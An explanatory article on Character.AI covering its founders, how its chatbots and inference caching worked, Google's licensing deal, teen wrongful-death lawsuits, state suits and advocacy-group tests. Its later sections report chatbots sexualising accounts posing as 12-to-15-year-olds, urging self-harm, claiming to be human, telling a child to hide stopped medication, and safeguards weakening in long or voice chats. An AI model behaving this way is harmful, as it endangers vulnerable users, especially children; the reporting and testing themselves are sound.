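# Character.AI: its companion chatbots, the Google deal, the lawsuits over teenagers and the bankruptcy

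## What was Character.AI, how did its chatbots work, and what did Google pay for?

Character.AI is a website and mobile app where people chat with chatbot personas, called characters, such as a video-game hero, Albert Einstein or a sympathetic therapist. Each character is based on a short description, usually written by a user. Such products are called companion chatbots because their makers build them for continuing social, emotional or role-play conversation rather than for tasks.

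Character Technologies, the company behind the app, was founded in November 2021, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had both recently left Google. They opened a test version to the public in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and rehired both men, for a reported $2.7 billion. On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which under US law lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or finds a buyer.

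### The founders and their reasons

De Freitas had wanted to build chatbots since his childhood in Brazil. At Google he started one, Meena, in the fifth of the working week that the company let engineers spend on projects of their own, and he talked colleagues into giving him their allotments of computing time. Shazeer told that story on a podcast, No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023). He was the better known of the two. He had worked on Google's advertising system, and in 2017 he co-authored the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. (A language model is a system that learns from text to predict the next word, and so can write a reply one word at a time.)

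*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described the chatbot Meena. Adiwardana is De Freitas, listed under the last part of his full name. The model had 2.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learned from 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Human judges marked each reply on whether it made sense and whether it was specific to what the other person had just said. The full version of Meena averaged 79% and people averaged 86%. The score rose almost in step with the model's skill at predicting the next word, which mattered later because it meant that a bigger model would probably converse better, without anyone having to write rules for good conversation.

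Google renamed the project LaMDA and enlarged it. The largest version reported in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 1.56 trillion words of text. The system drafted several candidate replies, discarded those that a classifier scored as unsafe, and sent the highest-ranked of the rest. The ranking included a new quality, interestingness, which paid raters judged by whether a reply would catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity. The team said this goal was distinct from keeping the user talking. It also found that making the model larger improved safety much less than quality, and that a few lines of sample dialogue could get the model to play a role fairly well, which is more or less how Character.AI's characters work.

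Google kept LaMDA largely to itself while it worked on safeguards. Shazeer said he left because there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun" (Shazeer and Wang, 2023, *Universally Accessible Intelligence*). On the No Priors podcast, he explained this by comparing how much a large company risks with how much it stands to gain, and said the startup's plan was to build something and launch it as fast as possible.

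Loneliness was part of Character.AI's pitch from the beginning. In October 2022, three weeks into the public test, Shazeer told the Washington Post that millions of people were "feeling isolated or lonely or need someone to talk to" (Tiku, 2022, *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*). A year later he called loneliness "a very, very cool problem" and companionship a good first use for advanced AI. He said a medical product would be slow to launch because its makers would have to be very careful about false information, but of an AI friend he said, "It's just entertainment, it makes things up. That's a feature." He wanted to move at once, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems". He liked to joke that Character.AI wouldn't replace Google but was "going to replace your mom" (Fortune, 2023).

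These remarks are unguarded, partly because the interviewers had little reason to press him on what could go wrong. Sarah Wang, who interviewed him in September 2023, sat on Character.AI's board and worked at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that had invested in the company. Elad Gil, a host of No Priors, had also invested.

He and De Freitas did know of one risk. Both had co-written the LaMDA paper, which, as Tiku pointed out, warned that people tend to "anthropomorphize and extend social expectations to nonhuman agents" even when they are fully aware of talking to an AI. The founders' answer was a line at the top of every chat, "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!", which De Freitas compared to the disclaimer on a film that takes liberties with real events. The line may keep users from taking a character's statements for fact, but it does little about the tendency to anthropomorphize,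 which the paper described in people who already know they are talking to a machine.

### One message through the system

Making a character took a minute. Shazeer said a name and a greeting were typically enough for a famous person or a well-known fictional character, since the model's training text probably included them. For anyone more obscure, the creator added an example conversation to show how the character should talk.

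When a user types a line to that character, the model receives a single text containing the character's definition, the recent conversation and the new line, and continues it in the character's voice. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In September 2023 Shazeer said Character.AI's limit was a few thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so "your lifelong friend remembers what happened for the last half hour".

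The model does not learn between messages. A character keeps its personality because the model's input can include the character's definition each time, and it can follow the conversation because the input also includes the recent chat. Anything that no longer fits in the context window is lost to the model unless another feature adds it back. Users disliked this, and Shazeer listed memory among the things the company most wanted to work on, because people wanted their virtual friends to remember them.

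Filters then screen the exchange. The company has published less about this step than Google did about LaMDA's filtering, but Shazeer told No Priors that the filters aimed to stop characters from encouraging users to hurt themselves or others, and to block pornography. "There's been a bit of protest around that," he added. So by April 2023, seven months after launch, the company knew that some users wanted sexual role-play enough to complain when it was blocked. Other test users objected to its steps against racial bias. There had also been a Hitler character, since removed. When Tiku asked about restrictions on creating such characters, Shazeer said the company was working on it.

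The last step happens later, when the company trains its next model. Wang (2023), in *Investing in Character.AI*, described a loop in which users' conversations, already in the billions, were used to improve the underlying model, which drew more users. By 2025 the company had its own Kaiju family of models, with 13, 34 and 110 billion parameters. Blockchain News, summarising a company post, reported that their training drew on user feedback and that they came with a safety classifier.

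A system like this yields personas that feel warm and attentive partly because its training text is full of people talking to each other. Shazeer also thought that assistants such as Siri and Alexa were dull because a single public persona must offend nobody, and that a thousand separate characters could each have opinions and moods. The feedback also came from people who had chosen to keep chatting. Wang praised the product for a "conversational empathy" that captures and holds the consumer's attention, which is close to the goal that the LaMDA team had distinguished from its own. Engagement also influenced engineering decisions. ZenML, a software company that collects case studies of language-model systems, records that Character.AI adopted one memory-saving design after establishing that it did not hurt engagement significantly.

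Character.AI did well on the usual measures. Wang reported 2.7 million characters after five months and an average of two hours a day per user. Shazeer specified that the average covered only people who had sent at least one message that day, so it excludes those who had tried the app and stopped using it. *Fortune* reported that by July 2023 users had sent nearly 133 million messages to a single character from the video game *Genshin Impact*, and that the user base skewed young.

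### How the company made replies cheap

Two hours a day of free conversation is expensive to supply because every token of every reply needs a full pass through the model. Training was a smaller concern. Shazeer said in 2023 that training the model then in use had cost about $2 million in compute, or processing capacity. In June 2024 the company explained in a technical post how it had cut the cost of generating replies. Park (2024), in *Character.AI*, reproduces most of the post.

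The bottleneck is memory, for a reason that takes a little explaining. When a transformer produces a token, it looks back over all the earlier ones. For each earlier token it needs two lists of numbers: a key, which marks what kind of information the token holds, and a value, which is the information. These do not change as the conversation goes on, so the system stores them instead of working them out again. The store is the key-value cache. Red Hat, the software company, gives its size for each token of text:

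2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Layers are the model's successive stages, heads are parallel look-back mechanisms within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each list. In an illustrative model with 48 layers, 64 heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 1,572,864 bytes, or about 1.57 MB, and a chat of 4,000 tokens takes up 6.3 GB. A graphics processor with 80 GB of memory could hold 12 such chats if it stored nothing else.

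Character.AI reduced nearly every term in that formula. Its first technique was multi-query attention, which Shazeer had introduced at Google in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019). All the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, so the number of sets falls from 64 to 1 and the illustrative figure falls to about 25 KB per token. The company also stored the numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves that figure. According to AI News' *Innovative AI Inference Techniques at Character.AI*, it trained its models in 8-bit form from the start. The common practice is to convert a finished model, which risks a mismatch between the two versions.

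Two more techniques shrank the number of tokens and layers that count. In five layers out of six the model looked back only 1,024 tokens, and only the sixth saw the whole conversation. Neighbouring layers also shared a cache, for a further saving of two to three times. Applied one after another to the illustrative model, the steps come out like this:

| Design | Cache for a 4,000-token chat |
|---|---|
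| 64 key-value heads, 16-bit numbers | 6.3 GB |
| 8 key-value heads, 16-bit numbers | 790 MB |
| 1 key-value head, 16-bit numbers | 98 MB |
| 1 key-value head, 8-bit numbers | 49 MB |
| The same, with 40 of 48 layers limited to 1,024 tokens | 19 MB |
| The same, with each cache shared by two or three layers | 6 to 9 MB |

The company itself claimed a smaller reduction, of more than 20-fold, because it compared against a better baseline. Most open models already let groups of heads share keys and values, as in the table's second row, and multi-query attention gives an eightfold reduction compared with those models.

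The average message on Character.AI came with a history of 180 earlier ones, and reprocessing them all for each reply would have cost far too much. So while the user was typing, the company moved the chat's cache of processed text to the server's ordinary memory, and it sent the next message to the same server. The software there found the longest stretch of text it had already processed and computed only what was new. The company put its "cache rate" at 95%.

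Outside researchers have tested part of this. In *Inference-Friendly Models With MixAttention*, Rajput, Sheng and colleagues (2024) built closely related models with short look-back and shared caches. They found that these models used much less memory and ran faster, with no loss of performance on short or long texts. They also found that a few layers with full look-back were crucial for long texts, which fits the company's decision to keep full look-back in one layer out of six.

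The only source for Character.AI's cost claims is the company itself. It said it was handling more than 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume, that its serving costs had fallen by a factor of 33 since late 2022, and that the same traffic would cost at least 13.5 times as much through leading commercial services. The engineering makes large savings believable, but the cost figures are all ratios. Without a dollar figure, outsiders couldn't tell whether someone who used the service for two hours brought in enough revenue to cover the cost of serving them. When asked about making money on the No Priors podcast, Shazeer joked that the company would lose money on every user and make it up in volume.

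### What Google bought

In March 2023 Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million funding round that valued Character.AI at $1 billion, according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. The company had 22 employees around that time and, by Harrison Dupré's account, no revenue. It raised a total of $193 million from venture investors, according to Tech Monitor.

The Google deal followed on 2 August 2024. (Some press accounts place it in September; the company announced it in August.) It had several parts:

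- **The licence.** Google received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language-model technology as it then stood. Character.AI could go on using that technology and could license it to others.
- **The people.** Shazeer and De Freitas rejoined Google with about 30 colleagues. ZenML counts 32 researchers, among them the entire pre-training team, the people who build a model from raw text. Most of the staff stayed behind, and The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* reported that they would carry on with the product. Dominic Perella, the general counsel and a former Snap executive, became interim chief executive.
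- **The money.** Existing investors had their shares bought out at a price that implied a valuation of $2.5 billion, two and a half times that of the year before. The startup also got new funding, Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024) reported, but did not disclose how much.

Most accounts, including Quartz (2026), put the whole arrangement at $2.7 billion. That figure comes from the press, and no public breakdown shows how much of it went on the licence, the investors or the people. The usual reading is that Google mainly wanted Shazeer. The terms fit that reading, since it would be strange to spend billions on just a non-exclusive licence to a small company's models.

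Google may have chosen not to buy the company because US law requires firms to notify the government, and wait, before they acquire shares or assets above a certain value. Hiring people is not such an acquisition, and a non-exclusive licence generally isn't one either, because the licensor keeps everything it had. According to the 2025 news item *Google is reportedly facing an antitrust probe over its Character.AI deal*, the arrangement technically involved no exchange of shares, even though investors were due a payout. Presumably Character.AI bought them out itself, with Google's money. Microsoft had made a similar deal with the startup Inflection a few months earlier, as had Amazon with Adept, and regulators were already looking at those deals.

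Avoiding the notification does not put a deal beyond the law. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the agreement to escape formal merger scrutiny. The report, Sisco (2025), in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots*, relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The department can challenge a transaction as anticompetitive whether or not the parties had to report it. Google replied that it was always happy to answer regulators' questions, that it had no ownership stake and that Character.AI remained a separate company. The inquiry was civil and at an early stage, and Bloomberg noted that it might lead to nothing. There appears to be no public sign since then of a complaint, a settlement or a formal end to it. (Google's distance from the startup came up again in a different kind of case,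 when bereaved families named it as a defendant.)

### The company without its founders

Character.AI had lost the people who built its models, and it changed course on the day the deal was announced. It would put less effort into training models from scratch and more into post-training, the later stage that shapes a finished model's behaviour. It would also have "the flexibility to use our own or externally available LLMs", according to a company statement quoted in Neowin's *Character.AI's founders to rejoin Google but chatbot firm will also get funding*. The company argued, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, that a chatbot maker had needed its own model in 2021 but no longer did, because others were now giving away good ones. Karandeep Anand became chief executive in 2025, and that year the company moved towards building on open models, whose parameters anyone can download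 and adapt. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* dates the company's public account of the Kaiju family to the same shift.

The argument was reasonable, but the change meant giving up some of the savings described in the 2024 post. A company chooses multi-query attention and the shared caches when it first trains a model, and ZenML says that Character.AI's control of the whole process had allowed designs that are not possible with somebody else's model. By Character.AI's own comparison, most open models needed a key-value cache eight times as large as multi-query attention did. The company could still keep the caching between messages and store numbers in 8 bits.

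Shazeer returned to Google as a vice-president of engineering and shared the leadership of Gemini, its main family of models. In June 2026, less than two years after his return, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) counted him as one of two prominent researchers whom Google DeepMind lost within a week. In *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, Siegler (2026) calls deals like this one "hackquisitions" and thinks they are turning out to be a disaster. Google's deal does look like a poor investment in one man's work, though outsiders can't put a value on what he added to Gemini in that time.

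## What did the families and the states allege, and what did the courts decide?

On 22 October 2024, less than three months after Google rehired Character.AI's founders, Megan Garcia sued the founders, Character.AI and Google in federal court in Orlando, Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. Garcia, a lawyer, later told a US Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the country to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

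### Sewell Setzer and the app

The following account is Garcia's, and no court ever tested it. Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when its app-store rating was 12 and over. He tried a teacher character and one described as a licensed therapist, but he mostly talked with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Some of the conversations were sexual. In one, the Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful to her and ignore other women. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without her.

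He quit the basketball team, spent more time alone and did worse at school. He also began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what she would say if he could come home right now. The chatbot replied, "please do my sweet king". He died soon afterwards.

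The hardest question at a trial would have been whether the app caused his death. "Come home" is ambiguous, and in an earlier exchange that Garcia herself quoted, Sewell promised the character that he would keep living. Her lawyers considered their strongest evidence to be another message, sent minutes before he died, but it is blacked out in the public version of their brief. Garcia told the senators that she had not seen her son's last words either, because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

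### Why the lawyers attacked the design

American courts have long rejected lawsuits that blame a death on somebody's words. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is usually an obstacle to such claims. Product-liability law is another, because courts don't generally count ideas or words as products. In its motion to dismiss, Character Technologies cited suits in which families had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song or the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer wrote, according to Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025).

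Garcia's lawyers therefore argued that the app itself was defective. A maker can be liable for harm caused by a product's defective design even if it was not careless. The defects, they said, included the following: Character.AI did not check ages, had no proper way to report trouble, and did not let users block indecent content. The characters also imitated people. They wrote "Uhm", stuttered and displayed three dots while "typing", and many insisted that they were human. Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, a firm not involved in the case, said the approach came from the "product liability tort playbook", according to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

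The court's order records no defendant invoking Section 230, the usual defence of internet companies. This part of a federal communications law stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that somebody else provided. The defence is probably absent because Character.AI's own model wrote the replies. The company might have tried it because users write the descriptions of characters, but Garcia alleged that even those characters depended mainly on the company's programming and training data.

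Eric Goldman, a law professor, points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the defendants asserted users' right to receive the content without taking a position on who had created it. He thinks this kept other defences open, such as denying in a defamation case that they publish anything, but meant giving up some of their best free-speech arguments.

The company also argued that its app was a service, not a product. Google said it had not made or distributed the app and was only an investor and a cloud computing supplier. The founders said a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

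### Judge Conway's order

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would plausibly add up to a legal claim. Judge Anne Conway signed her order on 20 May 2025, and the court filed it the next day. She dealt with the claims as follows:

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | Goes ahead | The app is a product where the claim concerns its design |
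| Failure to warn | Goes ahead | Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers |
| Negligence | Goes ahead | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Negligence by breaking a law against simulating sexual acts online for under-16s | Goes ahead | Neither side properly argued whether written role-play counts |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Goes ahead | Characters insisted that they were real people, and Sewell allegedly believed it |
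| Unjust enrichment | Goes ahead | The defendants took his fees and data, and it was too early to say whether he got fair value |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, with no second attempt | Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact, and the conduct was not aimed at his mother |

The wrongful-death claim went ahead too. Conway dropped Alphabet, Google's parent company, from the case at Garcia's own request.

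Some of these wins were narrow. On negligence, Garcia had argued that the company's control over its app gave it a special duty towards Sewell. Conway found no authority for that, because Florida law reserves such a duty for those with custody of a person, such as a hospital with a patient. She relied instead on the broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. The trade practices claim rested on Sewell's belief that the characters were real, because Garcia never specifically alleged that he thought the therapist character held a real licence.

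The product ruling mattered most for later cases. Conway noted that courts disagree about whether online platforms are products, and followed a Florida trial judge who had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit over a car crash. She held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that the claims concern faults in the app's design, but not where they concern the ideas or words users encountered in it. She reasoned that conversations may have harmed Sewell, but the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

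Goldman calls this line between design and content illusory, because nobody can explain what is wrong with an app's design without discussing what the app shows people. That is a fair criticism of some items on the list, such as a character's "Uhm", which is hard to call design when the rest of the same reply is called expression. The criticism is weaker for the missing age check, because a company could add one without changing what its characters say to adults. Goldman answered that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

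Conway also let Garcia pursue Google on two theories. The first was that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and the processors without which there would have been no product. Character.AI's resemblance to LaMDA, whose technology Google had made public, would not have been enough. The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Conway pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of Google's own chatbots, and to cloud services that Google had tailored to Character.AI's needs.

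The second theory looks weaker. As Goldman observes, Conway could not yet consider anything Google or the startup had done about those dangers after 2021. Someone can also know that people read too much into a chatbot's words without knowing that a particular app is defective. Google said that it "strongly disagrees" with the decision and that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

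Garcia conceded that the court had no jurisdiction over the founders under the ordinary rules, but argued that the company was merely their alter ego. Conway gave her 90 days to gather evidence before the founders could object again. Shazeer did, and in September 2025 Garcia's lawyers answered that he had been chief executive, majority shareholder and sole director, and had set up the company to escape Google's safeguards. The court appears not to have ruled on this before the case ended.

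### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of her young male customers. But she asked why the chatbots' output was speech at all. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining the similarity. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether any person makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts to remove. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

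Some of the coverage dropped the last three words, which had left open whether AI chat is speech. Courthouse News reported that the company could not use a free-speech defence, and quoted one of Garcia's lawyers, Matthew Bergman, as saying that a court had ruled for the first time "that AI chat is not speech". The company's spokesperson more accurately described the order as a sign that Conway was not ready to rule on all the company's arguments.

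The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, urged the judge to let an appeals court decide immediately whether a chatbot's output is speech. FIRE (2025) argued that the output carries the expression of the developers, who choose how to train and tune the model, and of the users who steer it. It warned that if the output were not speech, the government could control what AI systems tell people with almost no constitutional limit. It also argued that the defamation suits people were bringing against AI companies made little sense unless the output was speech.

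AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) makes the more precise objection that Barrett was writing about the rights of platforms that select other people's posts, while the right at issue in Garcia's case belonged to users who wanted to read newly written words. On this view, it didn't matter whether a human editor had made a choice. The article also cites the Supreme Court's video-game decision, which relied on features, such as characters and dialogue, that Character.AI plainly has.

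Garcia's side answered that the First Amendment protects expressions of human will. She compared the model to a parrot that predicts responses without understanding them, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. This explains why the model has no rights, which nobody had claimed it had, but it doesn't refute the reader's right to read what the model produces.

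Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, offers a better defence of letting the case proceed. She told Bloomberg Law, in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, that speech does not automatically get constitutional protection. Some states, for instance, make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. On that view, Garcia could have won even if the critics are right that the output is speech, but she would have had to show why these particular words, or the design around them, were not protected.

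The order established no facts about Sewell or the app, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. A defendant in federal court normally cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal early, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, but the parties settled before any appeals court decided the speech question.

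### The other families

In December 2024, the same two legal groups that represented Garcia sued the same five defendants in Texas on behalf of two parents and their children. The claims again combined product liability with consumer-protection law. According to Law360's summary of *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC* (2024), the families alleged that the app had encouraged a child to kill his parents.

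In that case, Character.AI's terms of service were an obstacle because they sent disputes to arbitration, a private process without a jury. Conway's order does not mention arbitration. One of the Texas mothers, who testified at the same Senate hearing as Garcia, said the company had forced her family into arbitration under terms her son supposedly accepted at 15, and had argued that those terms capped its liability at $100. The company denied ever asserting such a limit in her case. The family could respond that US law generally lets minors back out of contracts. The court in Texas never ruled on the merits.

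Three more federal complaints followed on 15 and 16 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta filed one in Colorado over the suicide of their 13-year-old daughter, Juliana Peralta. One of the complaints alleged that the programmers designed the app to abuse children and then marketed it to them as safe. A New York family was also suing by the time the cases settled.

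### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had agreed "to resolve all claims between them". The agreement covered Character Technologies, both founders and Google. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that Conway closed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or ask her to reopen it. Clare Duffy of CNN reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had also settled four other cases.

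The settlement took nine months to complete. Moen (2026) reconstructed the sequence from court dockets in *ai chatbot lawsuits*. The families' agreements were part of a "global settlement" with numerous claimants, which a California probate court approved in July 2026. A referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October, the day before the company filed for bankruptcy. Garcia dismissed her case on 15 October and the Texas families dismissed theirs on 21 October, both with prejudice, so they cannot bring the same claims again. The Colorado and New York cases ended the same way that month.

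The dockets do not disclose the terms of the settlements. Garcia's evidently included money, because an Orlando law firm asked the court for a percentage of it in February 2026, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how much the families received or how much of it Google paid. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

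### The states

State attorneys general can sue under consumer-protection law, which lets them avoid some of the legal obstacles the families face. A state that accuses a company of misleading parents about safety doesn't have to prove that a conversation caused a death. The First Amendment also gives false advertising little protection, whether or not it protects a chatbot's replies.

Texas was the first state to act, when its attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation of Character.AI and 14 other companies in December 2024 over children's privacy and safety. In August 2025 he opened a second, into whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly presented chatbots as mental-health tools. Neither investigation appears to have led to a suit against Character.AI.

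Kentucky sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026, a day after the notice of the Garcia settlement. Attorney General Russell Coleman alleged that they had marketed the app as safe for young people while it exposed them to sexual content and material about self-harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), he also alleged that some chatbots imitated characters from *Paw Patrol* and *Sesame Street*, and that until late 2025 the app accepted any birth date a user entered. Three of the five counts, including one over the collection of children's data, rest on consumer-protection and data-protection law. The fourth cites other state statutes and the Kentucky constitution, and the fifth is for unjust enrichment. Coleman wants $2,000 for each wilful violation, the company's profits from the alleged practices and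 a permanent ban on them.

Much of that complaint was blacked out until 7 October 2026, when Coleman filed a full version. It quotes chats from 2025 in which, he alleged, characters urged one user to starve and encouraged another who was thinking of self-harm. Reuters cautioned in Horwitz's *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (2026) that the circumstances behind the chats were unclear. Some could have come from people testing the app, and the filing does not give every user's age.

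An email to the company's help centre in March 2025 may prove more important. In it, a user complained that a chatbot had turned aggressive, called the user a mentally ill "kid" and urged suicide. If the email is genuine, someone told the company about the problem a year after Sewell's death and months before the company closed open-ended chat to minors. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz, though it has said that it prioritises users' safety. Google repeated that it had not helped develop the products.

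Pennsylvania brought its own suit in May 2026. Kentucky's case had produced no known ruling by early December. Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing laws of this kind. The two states can therefore still seek orders against Character.AI, but they will have to collect any penalties they win from the company through the bankruptcy court, along with its other creditors.

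## What is known about harm to users, and what was done about it?

The families' cases ended before any court had weighed the evidence, so most of what is known about harm comes from journalists, campaign groups and academics. A reporter who finds a dangerous character can't tell from that how many people chatted with it. Surveys can measure how common something is, but they usually can't establish its cause.

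### Characters that broke the company's rules

In October 2024 Drew Crecente discovered that someone had made a Character.AI chatbot of his daughter, Jennifer Ann, using her name and yearbook photograph. An ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. Later that month British reporters found characters imitating Molly Russell, who had killed herself at 14 after seeing material about suicide online, and Brianna Ghey, whom two teenagers had murdered when she was 16. The company removed the characters after it learned of them. Relatives described their distress themselves, so no study is needed to establish this harm, unlike the others in this section.

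The news site Futurism searched the platform repeatedly and, soon after Megan Garcia sued, found many characters devoted to suicide. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that their profiles often advertised skill in "suicide prevention", but the conversations romanticised suicide. One character discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line. Futurism pointed out at the time that the company's terms had banned glorifying suicide since at least October 2023. The company had also just added a pop-up that appeared when users typed certain phrases. On an account with its age set to 16, Futurism also found a "weight loss coach" that promoted anorexia.

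In December 2024 Futurism reported dozens of popular characters modelled on real school shooters. CNN still found some in March 2026, including one based on the Uvalde gunman that used a selfie he had taken. In a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, Character.AI's chatbots helped with 83.3% of requests about targets and weapons, according to Futurism.

Reporters found these characters with a search box, and one type was still there 15 months after the company could have read about it. This is good evidence of weak moderation, but a few dozen characters among millions are little guide to what an ordinary user saw.

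### Adults posing as children

The most detailed test is *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), by the parents' campaign group ParentsTogether Action, working with the campaign group Heat Initiative. Adult researchers opened accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. For each child, they picked ten characters that suited the child's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, mentioning the child's age in the first five minutes, and then held conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 that asked questions and offered ideas of their own.

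In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful replies, or one every four and a half minutes:

| Category | Harmful replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | A character playing a 34-year-old teacher confessed romantic feelings to a 12-year-old |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Characters insisted that they were human, or claimed to feel abandoned when the child was away |
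| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | A character recommended staging a fake kidnapping |
| Mental health risks | 58 | A character told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and hide it from her parents |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Characters repeated racial and gender stereotypes |

The total depends on choices the researchers made. They sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves, and they spent longest with the liveliest characters. They also ran no comparison with another app, so the rate can't be applied to a typical child's evening on Character.AI. The test does show that the app would produce such replies for a user who was plainly a child, since it did so hundreds of times. ParentsTogether published the transcripts, so anyone can check the labels.

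Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reached a similar verdict five months earlier. The organisation, which reviews media for families, tested the app with advice from psychiatrists at Stanford and rated its risk to minors "unacceptable". The app often refused typed requests from teenage accounts. In voice mode, however, the safeguards seemed to disappear for some testers, and one character would engage in sexual role-play with a user who had said they were 14. The reviewers also saw possible benefits for teenagers, who could write stories, rehearse difficult conversations or raise subjects they were not ready to discuss with anyone they knew. But the reviewers thought an ordinary AI assistant might be less risky for discussing such subjects.

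The Markup (2025) reported that Common Sense was also campaigning for two California bills on children and chatbots. So neither group was a neutral tester, and an independent laboratory would probably have also tested other apps for comparison.

### Characters that played therapists

Sewell Setzer had tried a character described as a licensed therapist, and many others like it were popular. *No license required* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) reports one open-ended conversation with each of five of the most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters. The safeguards weakened as the chats went on. Two characters eventually supported the user in coming off antidepressants under the character's supervision and wrote a personal schedule for doing so. One of the two urged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's.

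Five conversations are too few to estimate a rate, but the weakening is plausible. As a chat gets longer, it makes up more of the model's input, so a user who keeps complaining about a drug steers the model towards agreement.

Around the start of 2025, the American Psychological Association urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation and allied groups asked the FTC and state officials to investigate Character.AI and Meta for the unlicensed practice of medicine. Any Character.AI user could describe a character as a licensed therapist, although a person who falsely claims a therapist's licence can be prosecuted.

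### Studies of adult users

In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chats containing 464,687 messages in total. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of the donated chats, and romantic role-play in 68%.

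The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, belonging and support. People who used the app mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower than other users (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70), after adjusting for age, gender, relationship status and how intensively they used chatbots. The gap between single people and people in relationships was about the same, at 0.47. The companionship gap was wider among people who used the app intensively or confided in it more, but only when the researchers sorted users by their stated main purpose rather than by how they described their chatbots.

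Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being in the survey, but not in the smaller group that donated chats. Many users also said the app had eased their loneliness or lifted their mood, while others complained of becoming dependent on it and withdrawing from people.

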